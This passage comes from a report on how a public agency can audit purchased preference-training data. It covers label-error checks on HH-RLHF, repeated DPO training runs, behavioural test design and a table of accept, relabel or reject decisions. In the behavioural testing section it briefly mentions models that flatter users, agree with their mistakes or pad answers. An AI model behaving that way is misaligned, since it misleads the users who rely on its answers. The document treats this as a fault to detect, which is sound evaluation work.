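No public buyer or labelling company seems to have published an audit like this one. This fits the interviews by Harvey and colleagues, in which nearly everyone looked through some of their labels to see if they seemed right, but nobody wrote up the results.

The French government comes closest among public bodies. *compar:IA* (2026) describes its public website for comparing chatbots and collecting preferences in French, and lists possible biases in the data but does not measure them. Some users may not read both answers, and a slow reply may count against a model. Dataset builders sometimes publish a single check. *PIKA* (2025) reports that chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than rejected ones. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*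 reports that when three more AI models relabelled the answers, the preference stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in 1.2%. That rules out a quirk of one AI labeller but not an error that all four share.

In the most thorough audit, *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) examined the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. They grouped pairs with similar prompts and measured how much seeing one labelled pair changed a language model's prediction of the label on another. This method flagged about 5% of the pairs as inconsistent with others in their group and took under ten GPU hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the pair in its group that contradicted it most. It rated 32.4% of the flagged pairs as faulty, compared with 14.9% of a random sample.

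The 14.9% isn't a firm estimate of the label error rate. When the researchers had three AI models judge pairs from the test set, all three agreed on only 48% of them. Another AI review of the same dataset, in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), found the wrong answer preferred in 18 of 2,000 pairs, or 0.9%. The AI judge in that review could see which answer the annotator had chosen, while the judge in the Google audit saw each pair beside its strongest contradiction. These arrangements can bias a judge, the first toward accepting the label and the second toward rejecting it, which is a good reason to use a blind panel.

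### Training a model on the delivery

All these checks are indirect. What the agency really wants to know is whether the data produces a good assistant, and the closest test is to train one:

1. Choose an open model, an algorithm such as DPO and all the settings in advance.
2. Train the model on the delivered pairs and, separately, on a reference set of the same size.
3. Repeat both several times with different random seeds.
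4. Compare the resulting models on questions that the supplier has never seen.

The choice of reference set determines what the test measures. Comparing the delivery with an earlier one that worked well, or with a public dataset, tests the prompts, answers and labels together. To test only the labels, the agency could have its panel relabel, say, 5,000 of the delivered pairs and train on both versions. It also helps to train on the delivered pairs with the labels shuffled at random. If the real labels hardly beat the shuffled ones, they contain little that this model can use.

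Repeated runs are necessary because the differences can be small. Song, Watson and colleagues used DPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on the original HH-RLHF and on a version in which they had repaired the faults they found, with one full run on each. Accuracy at predicting test labels was 68.45% with the original data and 68.96% with the repaired data. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, five runs per dataset would detect a true difference of 1 point about four times in five. Detecting a difference of half a point as reliably would take 17 runs per dataset.

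Computing is cheap for a model of this size. At the speed Djuhera and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1 8B, one DPO run on 50,000 pairs takes about two GPU hours, so five runs on each of three datasets would take about 32. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is roughly $100. Human judging costs much more. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 3 points takes about 1,070 blind comparisons, or about 90 hours at five minutes each. An AI judge would be cheaper but might reward the same long answers that the annotators did.

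The test has serious limits as a condition of payment. Because a pair's value depends on the model and the algorithm, data that does little in this test might help the model the agency will use, and data that does well might not. Good labels on questions the model already answers well will produce no gain, and if the agency chose those questions, the supplier is hardly at fault. Harvey and colleagues make the related point that it is often hard to decide what a model trained on the labels should be able to do. The agency should therefore set the pass mark before delivery, treat a failure as a reason to investigate, and consider it together with the panel's results.

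### What behaviour tests can show without the data

A buyer of access to a finished model can test the model's behavior even without labels to audit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a protocol with 200 prompts in four groups: trauma, loneliness, neutral requests, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. The tester collects at least five answers to each prompt, with and without a system prompt, and measures features such as how soon an answer validates the user's feelings and whether it then suggests help.

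A benefits agency could use the same design with its own groups of questions. It could ask the same question in plain and in alarming words, include a false belief about the rules, or leave out a fact that the answer depends on. Answers to the same question resemble each other, so if their correlation is 0.5, 1,000 answers to 200 questions (five each) contain only about as much information as 333 independent answers. Detecting rare faults also takes many questions. If none of 300 questions produces a dangerous answer, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1%.

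These tests can show that a model pads its answers, agrees with users' mistakes or has changed since the last version, but not why. A habit of flattering users might come from the annotators, an AI labeller, the training algorithm, the system prompt or a deliberate decision by the developer. Comparing a model from just before preference training with one from just after it narrows the causes, and some open models come with both versions. Even then, preference training introduces the data and the algorithm together, so the buyer couldn't tell which was responsible. The tests also can't show how many annotators there were or how often they agreed.

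### Deciding what to do

TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* recommends a written record that would let an independent reviewer decide whether to accept a system, restrict its use, test it again or reject it. A buyer of preference data has similar choices, and can also have part of the dataset relabelled.

Relabelling works best when the fault has a clear boundary, such as one topic or one month. Relabelling only the pairs that an automatic method flags is much less effective. If the Google audit's rates applied to this delivery, about 7,450 of the 50,000 pairs would be faulty, and relabelling the most suspicious 5.3% of pairs would reach only about 860 of them. People should also do at least some of the relabelling. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork dataset, found that discarded pairs improved their reward models once relabelled, but that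 fully automatic curation didn't give satisfactory results.

| What the audit finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| Records are complete, the panel agrees with the labels about as often as with itself, and no strong pattern appears | Accept |
| The fault is limited to one topic, period or group of annotators | Relabel that part, then audit a new random sample from it |
| Annotators are consistent but apply a different standard, or the agency's own instructions were unclear | Renegotiate the instructions and who pays for new labels |
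| Many raw labels are missing, results on known-answer pairs are near chance, or undeclared AI labelling is widespread | Reject |
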